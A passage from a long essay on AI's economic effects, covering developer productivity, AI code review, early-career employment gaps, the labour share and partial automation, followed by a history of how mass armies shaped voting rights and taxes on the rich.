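He and colleagues can trace only part of the doubling to each developer's own use of AI. They compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI could have caused it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by about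 44 per cent in code projects created since 2022. In older projects the gain was about 12 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The extra pull requests all needed a review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company met most of the extra demand with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that programmers later had to reverse did not rise, but this is a crude measure of quality that misses problems that build slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain.

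The total number of changes also grew faster than the number per developer, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting changes. By the headcount test, AI looks like a complement here, but some of those people were managers who had returned to coding, so the increase doesn't show how many people the company hired.

The company's target covered work only up to the merge, before anyone outside the company had used the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also examined what happened after that point. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Because many programmers now use AI privately, comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters from the same year would have understated the effect.

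| Stage of the work | Output after adopting the AI tools (1 before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Each later stage needs more human work, such as testing, review and deciding when a product is ready, so these stages are bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which makes AI's output a very poor substitute for that effort.

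A rough calculation shows how strong this limit is. In the formula that Autor takes from Jones and Tonetti, making a share *s* of the tasks free and instant multiplies output by 1 / (1 − *s*) when the elasticity is 0.5, but only by the cube root of that number when it is 0.25. If writing code is half the cost of software, then at the lower elasticity, making it free would raise output by 26 per cent if people spent the same time as before on everything else. If the programmers moved all their freed time to testing, reviewing and releasing, output would rise to about 2.5 times its old level. Much of the possible gain depends on reorganizing the work. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move resources to the last stages.

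Customers may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores and found that the number had risen since mid-2025 in three of them but hardly at all in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The figures also leave out software that firms write for themselves or sell to other firms.

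Human input also appears to be a bottleneck at Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

The 88 per cent figure is a share of changes, but the demand for programmers depends on hours. Suppose 1,000 changes used to take eight hours each, or 8,000 hours in all, and AI now makes 120 of them alone. If people spend one hour on each of the other 880, the work takes 880 hours, a reduction of 89 per cent. If they spend seven hours on each, it takes 6,160 hours, a reduction of 23 per cent. People still work on 88 per cent of the changes in both cases, just as nearly every Ukrainian ground robot needs a human operator whether that person runs one robot or twenty.

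### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, so the researchers see no widespread loss of jobs.

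Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below what it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 is 19 per cent less than 110). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed. Using job advertisements, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that firms adopting AI began in 2023 to cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22 per cent, according to a summary in Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young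 people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

Employment losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who classified occupations using Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude. Employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly work alongside AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach from books, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on skills people learn by practice.

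Whether AI caused any of this is in dispute. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The employment gap shrinks after controlling for how much education each occupation requires, though education may be part of how AI has its effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which include few small firms, than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring are in the same direction but depend more on the exact method.

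High interest rates are the main rival explanation, because they hit technology firms hard from 2022. Autor's lecture cites work by Iscenko and Millet that compares job advertisements in exposed occupations with the US central bank's interest rate. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates also don't explain why the losses are concentrated in jobs that people use AI to automate.

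Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found in a national survey that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change these results.

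The payroll and unemployment findings can both be right. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten who would have become programmers take other work instead. The groups are now 90 and 110, a gap of 18 per cent, although nobody is unemployed. The payroll figures are similar, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent. This still does young people some harm, because employment grew in every older age group in the sample, by as much as 11 per cent in one, and a graduate who has to change plans may earn less for years. The 19 per cent gap is therefore fairly good evidence that employers want fewer beginners in exposed jobs, but poor evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

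### The American labour share in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the records begin. Autor and Kausik used a different measure, so the figure does not show a drop from their 58.4 per cent in 2019.

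AI may have contributed to the fall in employees' share of gross domestic income, but that share began falling decades before anyone used language models at work. The rest of that income includes profits, rent, interest, taxes on production such as tariffs, and an allowance for the wear of equipment. Growth in any of these lowers employees' share, even if no machine has taken over a task.

The AI boom could also lower labour's share of national income without replacing any workers. If national income rises by 1 per cent and all of the increase goes to the owners of chip makers and data centres, a labour share of 50 per cent falls to about 49.5 per cent. A decline due to automation should be largest in the industries that have handed the most work to AI, but the national figure doesn't separate industries.

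### When firms stop short of full automation

A firm that can automate most of a task may still prefer to leave some of it to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the cost of accuracy. Good results are fairly cheap, but each further improvement takes much more data and computing power and saves less in wages. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than it saves.

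Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 a year in wages, and each halving of the work left to people makes the AI system four times as expensive. The table compares a firm that builds its own system with one that buys from a supplier that spreads its costs across 100 customers.

| Share of the work AI does | Wages still paid | Yearly cost of the AI system | Total, one firm alone | Total, 100 firms sharing |
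|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 | $50,020 |
| 75% | $25,000 | $8,000 | **$33,000** | $25,080 |
| 87.5% | $12,500 | $32,000 | $44,500 | $12,820 |
| 93.75% | $6,250 | $128,000 | $134,250 | **$7,530** |
| 96.9% | $3,125 | $512,000 | $515,125 | $8,245 |

A firm acting alone does best by automating three-quarters of the task and paying people to do the rest. When 100 firms share the cost, each does best by automating about 94 per cent of it, which cuts its remaining wage bill by another three-quarters.

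Li and colleagues estimated the cost of automating tasks with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They considered 420 tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate the work had to be. A firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The proportion rises sharply when firms share a system, and firms that adopt a shared system usually leave only a small part of the task to people.

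They conclude that partial automation is often the lasting result rather than a step on the way to full automation. This seems too confident for language models, because their makers already spread the cost of accuracy over a huge number of customers, which puts buyers closer to the last column of the table. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, by contrast, the cost of using a person or an AI is proportional to the share of the task each does, so the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper. People then keep a part only if a rule requires it or the costs are exactly equal. Partial automation will probably last longest where mistakes are very expensive or where the work is so specific to one firm that no supplier can spread the cost over many customers.

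Models that work longer without help also need less supervision. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check an agent's work and restart it. If each agent works for half an hour at a time, one person can keep four running. If each works for eight hours and the check still takes ten minutes, one person can keep 49 running. But longer work may take longer to check. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were larger than others and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to the merge, even after adjusting for size.

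Greater independence in AI may also change which workers gain. Autor describes an experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 to 17 minutes and raised quality by 18 per cent, and the weakest writers improved the most. In a model by Ide and Talamàs, AI that only gives advice helps the least knowledgeable people most. When AI can do the work alone, it competes with them, while the most knowledgeable gain because they can direct many AI workers. Autor finds the model elegant but far too simple, and doubts its relevance. Still, the model fits the contrast between the experiment, where AI was a writing aid, and the payroll data, where beginners lose ground in jobs that people use AI to automate.

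### AI and the military machines compared

Review and release now slow software development much as the last few miles from the station slowed rail transport. Railways needed more horses for decades, until trucks could make those short trips. The software company also needed more reviewing, but it had an automatic substitute within months. A bottleneck that would once have created work for a generation may now create it for much less time.

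The relative price of AI also favours replacement more than the price of most military machines did, because conscripts cost the state little and programmers are expensive. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month in nine months, and the higher figure comes to about $19 per pull request. If a developer earned $10,000 a month, a hypothetical salary, their time would have cost about $470 per pull request before AI and about $230 afterwards. Even if AI accounts for only part of that saving, it costs much less than the labour it saves. The task models imply that so large a saving should help workers elsewhere, but it also gives employers a strong reason to automate the remaining work.

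Office AI differs most from military mechanization in the demand for more output. Armies wanted ever more firepower and drone video, but total use of new apps has not grown. If each developer releases 30 per cent more software and customers want the same number of releases, the industry needs 23 per cent fewer developers. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has still grown slightly, so demand for most of their work has kept up so far. Some software firms may also behave like rival armies, each adding features because its competitors do.

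### Whether AI can also do the support work

Armies found other work for most of the people whose tasks machines took over, such as the grooms who became drivers and mechanics. These jobs lasted because trucks needed people to drive and repair them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because a system with general skills might learn new jobs as soon as they appear. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to.

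The strongest evidence for their argument is the rise of AI review, since reviewing was the kind of support work that AI-written code created. But this evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI, and nobody yet knows how the change affected the quality of its software. The Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence because it leaves out dealing with clients and colleagues, which much support work involves. Eastwood reports that Demirer expects AI to clear many of the remaining bottlenecks, except in processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

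The support work that remains also takes more skill than driving a truck did. People who check AI's work have to spot plausible mistakes, which usually takes years of practice. This fits the payroll data, in which experienced workers have done well while beginners have lost ground. An army that stopped recruiting privates would run out of sergeants, and firms that hire few beginners may likewise run short of experienced reviewers, although each firm can hope to hire people trained elsewhere.

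Experienced people may also lose some of their skill. Autor reports a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no comparison group and the patients may have differed, so it doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. If the effect is real and widespread, people will get worse at checking AI's work as more comes to depend on their checks.

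Physical support work looks safer. Schaal scored 19,000 work tasks for how well AI could automate them and found management, science and engineering the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. The mechanic's job that a displaced groom could take in 1918 is therefore among the harder ones for AI to take over. A programmer who loses the reviewing work too could still learn to repair machines, but that would be a much bigger change than the groom's move to the motor pool, and it would probably mean lower pay.

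## What mass armies did for the bargaining power of ordinary people

If machines can reduce people's bargaining power as well as their wages, the effect should show in what states gave their citizens during and after the century of mass armies, between the railway and the guided missile. Many historians and political scientists think that ordinary people in that century won the vote, public welfare and heavier taxes on the rich in exchange for military service. The evidence is fairly good for taxes and mixed for the vote. It is weak for the idea that people lose such gains when the state stops needing soldiers.

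### What rulers need and what people can withhold

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) places the book in a line of thought that began with Max Weber and Gaetano Mosca. Andreski compared societies by their military participation ratio, the proportion of the population that the state uses in war, which for a modern army is practically the mobilization rate. He expected a wide gap between the top and bottom of society where a few well-armed men, such as knights, could win battles, and he expected that gap to narrow where a state needed much of its population to fight.

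The claim goes beyond modern Europe. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) mentions Athens in the sixth and fifth centuries BC, which extended citizens' rights to poorer men when it needed them as foot soldiers and sailors.

For much of European history, however, rulers were shorter of money than of men. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, describe how kings in early modern western Europe negotiated with elites for the taxes and loans they needed to pay for gunpowder armies. These negotiations took place in what became representative assemblies, where landowners and merchants got the seats because they could withhold money. In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), a comparative history that begins in the ancient world, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth similarly argue that elites shared power with poorer people mainly when wars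 required large numbers of poorer people to serve.

The state can imprison men who refuse conscription, but those it conscripts may still hide, desert, surrender early or do as little as possible, and officers can't watch a million men at once. The political scientist Margaret Levi argues in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) that people accept conscription more readily when they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share. Australia's government asked voters to approve conscription for overseas service in 1916 and 1917. Voters refused both times, and Australia fought the First World War overseas with volunteers.

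### Why a vote is worth more than a promise

A government that needs willing soldiers could pay them or promise them pensions. It is less obvious why a rich elite would give votes to a poor majority that will then tax it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that it does so because the poor have reason not to believe its promises. The elite will share its income while revolution threatens and stop when the danger passes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its explanation of the economics prize that the two shared that year.

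In an invented example of their model, a poor household earns 60 a year when the average is 100. The state divides tax revenue equally, but it can tax at most 25 per cent, because above that rate people would move their work out of the tax collector's reach. With full redistribution, the household keeps 45 after tax and receives 25, for a total of 70. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave the household with 67 a year.

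The elite redistributes only in years when revolution is possible, and the chance of that in any year is *q*. If the household values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, then the elite's promise, made in a dangerous year, is worth as much as a steady income of

*70 − 9 × (1 − q)*

If *q* is 0.1, the promise is worth about 62, so the poor would rather revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, because the poor will then choose the full 70 every year. If *q* is 0.9, the promise is worth about 69, and the elite can keep power by paying. The dividing line is a *q* of two-thirds. So the poor get welfare if they could revolt almost every year, and the vote if they can revolt only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, built a welfare state early.

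In this model the poor threaten the elite with revolution. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the threat is instead that soldiers who have been cheated will not fight hard in the next war, and the country will lose it. Wars in their model are more likely just after another war than in a long peace.

Suppose a rich household earns 200 a year and the concession, whether welfare or the vote, costs it 20 of that. The chance of war is 10 per cent in the year after a war and 1 per cent a year after that, and the household discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. Keeping the promise is worth a steady 180 a year. The table shows the value of breaking it, also as a steady yearly income.

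| Income the rich lose for good in a defeat | Value of breaking the promise just after a war | Value of breaking it in a long peace | What the elite concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 191 | 194 | Nothing |
| 50% | 177 | 184 | The vote |
| 80% | 163 | 174 | Welfare without the vote |

If defeat would cost the elite half its income, it would keep a promise of welfare just after a war but break it in a long peace. Soldiers can foresee this, so the elite has to grant the vote while the danger is fresh, thereby giving up control of the later decision. If defeat would cost 80 per cent, fear alone would make the elite keep its promise, so soldiers believe it. If defeat would cost only 20 per cent, the elite does better by conceding nothing and risking defeat.

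Ticchi and Vindigni find a historical case for each row. Prussia had enemies on several sides and few natural borders. It abolished serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon had crushed its army, and made every man liable for military service in 1814. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889, but Prussia's upper classes kept real power. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote. By Ticchi and Vindigni's account, most Latin American and African states fought no mass wars in the twentieth century and developed neither lasting democracy nor a large welfare state.

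The model fits the history less closely than it appears to, because nobody measured how much each elite stood to lose, and it is easy to call a threat "intermediate" after seeing that a country became democratic. France was as exposed to invasion as Germany, but Frenchmen had the vote in 1848, and the Third Republic was a democracy. In 1917, when Germany's danger was at its height, the Kaiser promised that Prussians would have an equal vote once the war ended. Under the model, greater danger should have made that promise less necessary.

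### Taxes on the rich

Taxes allow a more exact test, because governments publish their rates. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who also worked on the study of army sizes, collected top tax rates for many countries over two centuries. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their 2016 book, reports that the average top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 per cent in countries that did not. The first increase is 52 points larger than the second, a difference far too large to come from a general trend. The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates were already high.

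Democracy explains much less of the rise in top tax rates than war does. In 1900 the average top income tax rate was lower in advanced economies with universal male suffrage than in those without it, and rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country adopted it. Scheve and Stasavage report in *The Conscription of Wealth* that without war, neither a wide suffrage nor a left-wing government brought large increases in progressivity. Taxes on inherited wealth followed the same pattern. According to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that, in a large group of rich countries, wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served raised top income tax rates substantially and that the increase lasted.

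Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2015) that the wars changed which arguments people found persuasive. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, it seemed fair to take more of rich men's wealth. They cite Britain's chancellor, David Lloyd George, who said in 1914 that men who could not volunteer were "not going to grudge a fair share of their possessions". In the British Parliament, the share of tax fairness arguments that appealed to this kind of compensation rose from under 6 per cent before the war to 62 per cent during it.

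Hemel doubts that arguments about fairness led to higher taxes on the rich. The category was broad and included complaints about consumption taxes, which have nothing to do with conscription. Compensating soldiers would also justify higher taxes on everyone at home, not only on the rich. Hemel suggests that poor and middle-income people got more because the state was short of young men to fight, so they could demand more in return for supplying them. If so, politicians were using the language of fairness to describe the result of a bargain. This explanation fits Andreski's idea better than the fairness explanation does, but neither easily explains why Britain's top tax rate was 60 per cent in 1920 and 1921, when the government was sending its soldiers home.

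War debt is a simpler explanation. Some governments came out of the wars owing more than 150 per cent of a year's national output, and the rich were the obvious people to tax. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev 2025) separates the effect of debt from that of sacrifice by comparing towns within Britain, which shared the same national debt although some had lost many more of their conscripts than others. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead British servicemen with the 1911 census to estimate the death rate among conscripts in 509 constituencies in England and Wales.

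Left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in the elections of 1918 to 1935 for each extra percentage point of conscripts killed. A death rate about 3 points higher across the country would have given the left 91 more seats over the seven general elections, or about 13 at each. In 424 House of Commons votes on tax, members from constituencies with more deaths were more likely to support progressive taxes, whatever their party. The link was strongest among Conservatives, who had the most reason to oppose such taxes.

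These effects are modest, but they show how soldiers' families could get their side of the bargain after the army had stopped needing them. The government had given many of them the vote in 1918, and members of Parliament responded to how they used it. The vote has roughly this role in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, where it lets people enforce a bargain in peacetime. Tchaouchev does not claim to rule out debt as a further cause. Bereavement did not always push voters to the left. Tchaouchev cites research finding that heavier losses helped the socialists in Italy but the extreme right in Germany.

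Mobilization raised taxes on the rich more in some countries than in others. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, compared 20 developed economies and found that countries whose factories, housing and other capital were severely damaged raised these taxes much less. German politicians after the Second World War worried that high taxes would leave too little money for rebuilding. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to block the increases.

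These two findings are hard to reconcile. Dorr and Shin's argument seems to predict the heaviest taxes where bombing did the most damage, because bombing makes owners poorer, but Haffert finds the opposite. Still, both imply that a state's need for soldiers did not alone determine how heavily it taxed. In Haffert's account, the state also needed the owners of capital, so they too had something to withhold.

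Ordinary people also paid more tax. The number of Americans who owed federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. The rich paid a much higher rate than before, but millions of families with sons in uniform began to pay income tax for the first time. Even so, Onorato and colleagues note that the share of income going to the richest fell sharply in the countries that fought the mass wars, so most people probably gained from the bargain.

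### War and the vote

Britain's reform of 1918 is the clearest case of votes in exchange for service. Britain had mobilized 6.2 million men for the war, about 13 per cent of its population. Around two in five British men could not vote before the war, and the government could hardly deny the vote to soldiers returning from France. The Representation of the People Act raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. Men who had served in the war could vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and Parliament took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

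The timing elsewhere is also suggestive. Ticchi and Vindigni list eleven Western countries that adopted universal suffrage, and nearly all did so during or shortly after a world war. But the list includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral in the First World War, and Norway had equal and universal suffrage before the war began. In 1910, 33 per cent of Norwegians had the vote, compared with 18 per cent of the British and 22 per cent of Germans.

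Neutral countries also needed soldiers. The Dutch kept about 200,000 men, roughly 3 per cent of the population, under arms to guard their borders. But the revolution in Germany probably moved the Swedish parliament in late 1918, since Swedish conservatives dropped their resistance to extending the vote within weeks of the Kaiser's fall. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's account more than Andreski's. Britain's earlier reforms also fit their account better. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when the army was small and made up of volunteers, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that the threat of revolt and rivalry within the elite explain those reforms better than war does.

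Democracy has also spread without mass war. Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Argentina and Poland all became democracies between the 1970s and 1990, and none of their governments was trying to raise a mass army at the time. This weakens the theory's claim about Latin America in particular, since most of the region now holds competitive elections without having fought such wars.

War can also make a country less democratic. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) studied all conflicts since 1948 and found that the start of a conflict caused a large decline in democracy that continued for nearly a decade and did not reverse. Governments censored the press, purged judges and suspended constitutions. The decline appeared only in certain conflicts, such as civil wars, first-time conflicts and those the government won. A government fighting its own citizens has little reason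 to give them power, so this finding does not contradict the argument about mass armies. But it shows that the argument applies to a particular way of fighting foreign enemies, not to war in general.

### What women gained from war work

Women rarely fought in the First World War, but they replaced men in factories, offices and transport, and armies could not have kept fighting without them. Ticchi and Vindigni treat this work as another form of military service. In September 1918, President Woodrow Wilson asked the American Senate to give women the vote, calling it essential to the war and saying "We have made partners of the women in this war". Suffrage campaigners had threatened to reduce their war work if women did not get the vote. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920.

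The details of other countries' reforms fit this explanation less well. The British act of 1918 gave women the vote only if they were over 30 and met a property qualification, so most of the young women who had filled shells in the munitions factories did not get it until 1928. French women did much the same work, and the lower house of parliament voted to enfranchise them in 1919, but the Senate rejected the measure in 1922, and French women first voted in 1945. New Zealand had given women the vote in peacetime, in 1893.

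Women's war work probably helped them win the vote by weakening the argument that people who did not defend the state should not govern it. But war work did not reliably lead to the vote. In Britain, munitions workers were not the first women to get it, and French women waited a generation longer than German women. Whether reform followed depended on how well campaigners had organized beforehand and on who could block it. In France, the Senate could, and many of its members feared that women would vote as their priests advised.

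### Why a needed group may have little power

Being needed gives a group bargaining power only if the group can refuse. Many governments relied on conscript armies but gave their soldiers few new rights.

The Soviet Union put around 34 million people in uniform in the Second World War, and its survival depended on them. They gained no real vote, and the state sent many soldiers who returned from German captivity through screening camps. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) found that Marxist-Leninist governments kept more full-time troops per 1,000 people than others, and argued that the structure of a regime determines the size of its army. If that is right, a high military participation ratio may reflect a government's power over its people as much as the people's bargaining power.

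Nazi Germany is a harder case, because its leaders remembered the collapse of 1918 and feared another. The historian Götz Aly described the regime as an "accommodating dictatorship" that bought support by giving ordinary people tax breaks and being strict with the well-off. Buggeln, in *Was Nazi Germany an “Accommodating Dictatorship”?*, objects that this claim must be tested against other countries' taxes. Germany's top rate of income tax during the war was about 65 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent in Britain and 94 per cent in America. All three countries needed a mass army, but the two democracies taxed the rich much more heavily.

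Coercion accounts for much of the difference. A state that can shoot deserters and punish their families can concede less in return for obedience. In 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered units stationed behind unreliable troops to stop them from retreating. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that such measures are imperfect and that fear alone can't make men fight well. That may be true of initiative in battle, but the Red Army won its war, so coercion combined with patriotism and hatred of the invader can evidently make soldiers fight well enough to win.

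To bargain, people also need to be able to act together. One soldier who refuses to attack faces a court martial, but half a division is harder to punish. In the spring of 1917, soldiers in a large part of the French army refused to go on attacking, though they continued to hold their trenches. The army executed a few dozen of them, but it also suspended the great offensives and gave the troops better food and more leave. The soldiers won these concessions because they refused at the same time and because German troops were a few hundred metres away. Russian soldiers went further that year, and the garrison of the capital helped bring down the Tsar.

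Organization also explains why two groups may get very different rewards for similar service. Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life, and argues that it varies from group to group and depends on how militarized the society is. Black Americans are an example. The Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1869, gave black men the vote after about 180,000 of them had served in the Union army. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", but within a generation Southern states took the vote away through taxes, tests and violence. Several hundred thousand black men served in the First World War, and most of those who went home to the South still could not vote. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down party primaries open only to white voters, and a leading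 reporter on the court linked the decision to wartime sacrifice. Federal law did not protect black voters effectively until 1965, after a long and well-organized civil rights movement and without a mass war.

People also gain bargaining power when they can refuse a bad offer and earn a living elsewhere, but a conscript usually has only one army to serve in. Workers in war industries were better placed because factories competed for them. To limit this competition, Britain's government made it hard in 1915 for munitions workers to change jobs without a certificate from their employer. It abolished the certificates in 1917 after widespread strikes. British trade unions grew from about 4 million members in 1914 to about 8 million in 1920. Some of the gains that historians credit to the mass army may therefore have come from the labour shortage at home, which mobilization also caused but which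 benefited people who could change jobs or strike.

As the United States prepared to end the draft, it roughly doubled the basic pay of new recruits in late 1971, because they could now choose civilian jobs instead. Individual soldiers had more bargaining power than conscripts, but young men as a group had less, because the government no longer needed most of them and they had no draft to resist.

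### After the mass army

Britain and the United States, and later France, Italy and Spain, ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone as a result. If rights and taxes were given in return for military service, one might expect governments to withdraw them once they no longer needed the service, but this did not happen with the vote. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after protesters had argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote, and kept it there after the draft ended. Britain had made the same change in 1969, nine years after it stopped calling up conscripts, so the argument about fighting was not necessary for the change.

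The commitment models predict that the vote will last, and Acemoglu and Robinson simply assume that an elite can't take it back. Its permanence made the vote worth more than money to people who expected the emergency to pass. The survival of democracy is therefore evidence against the strong claim that democracy depends on the state's continuing need for soldiers, but not against the weaker claim that mass armies helped to create it.

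Taxes on the rich fell, and Scheve and Stasavage connect this with the disappearance of mass war. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, they argue that supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the wars faded. The timing does not fit well with a direct link between the tax cuts and a reduced need for soldiers.

| | End of conscription | Top rate of income tax at that time | When the large cuts came |
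|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 (last call-up) | About 89% | To 60% in 1979 and 40% in 1988 |
| United States | 1973 | 70% | To 50% in 1982 and 28% in 1988 |
| Germany | 2011 | 45% | From 53% to 42% between 1999 and 2005, while it still had conscripts |

Britain kept very high top tax rates for nineteen years after its last call-up. Germany cut its rates while it was still drafting young men, though far fewer than in earlier decades. Hemel adds that the top American rate stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70 per cent just as the United States was sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam. Inertia could explain such delays, but then the theory would be hard to test, because cuts at any date would fit it. High inflation, freer movement of capital and a change in economic opinion all came in the 1970s and 1980s, and any of them could have lowered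 top rates even if military technology played no part.

While taxes on the rich fell, public social spending in the rich countries of the OECD rose from about 15 per cent of national output in 1980 to more than 20 per cent four decades later. Much of the increase went on pensions and health care for ageing populations. Retired people no longer worked and were of no military use, but they voted in large numbers, which suggests that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs.

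People may also have lost some influence over decisions about war. Voters have more reason to object when leaders must send conscripts from every part of society, so a small volunteer army might make war politically easier. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence that conscription restrains leaders inconclusive at best, and argues that researchers should look at the size of the army relative to the population. A draft that takes one young man in fifty affects few families. On this view, the shrinking of armies would have reduced public influence more than the change in how governments recruit.

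The decline of mass armies only partly tests what happens to people when the state stops needing them. Rich countries stopped needing most of their young men as soldiers but still needed them as workers and taxpayers. In most of these countries, taxes on ordinary wages and consumption, together with social insurance contributions, pay for most government spending. Workers also had bargaining power that didn't depend on military service, since a strike could still stop the trains in 1980.

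## What AI could do to the bargaining power of workers and citizens

When governments stopped needing mass armies, young men could still bargain as workers, but machines can weaken that position too. Firms tend to automate the jobs in which workers have won the best terms, and they can use the possibility of automation to hold down pay. Economists have measured both effects. Arguments about citizens are broader and concern what would happen to votes, taxes and public services if neither employers nor the state needed most people. Nobody can measure that yet, so those arguments depend entirely on their premises.

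### Automating the jobs that pay a premium

Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. A union may have won the higher wage, a licence may keep competitors out, or the employer may pay extra so that people work hard and stay. Rents do not include extra pay for rare skills or danger.

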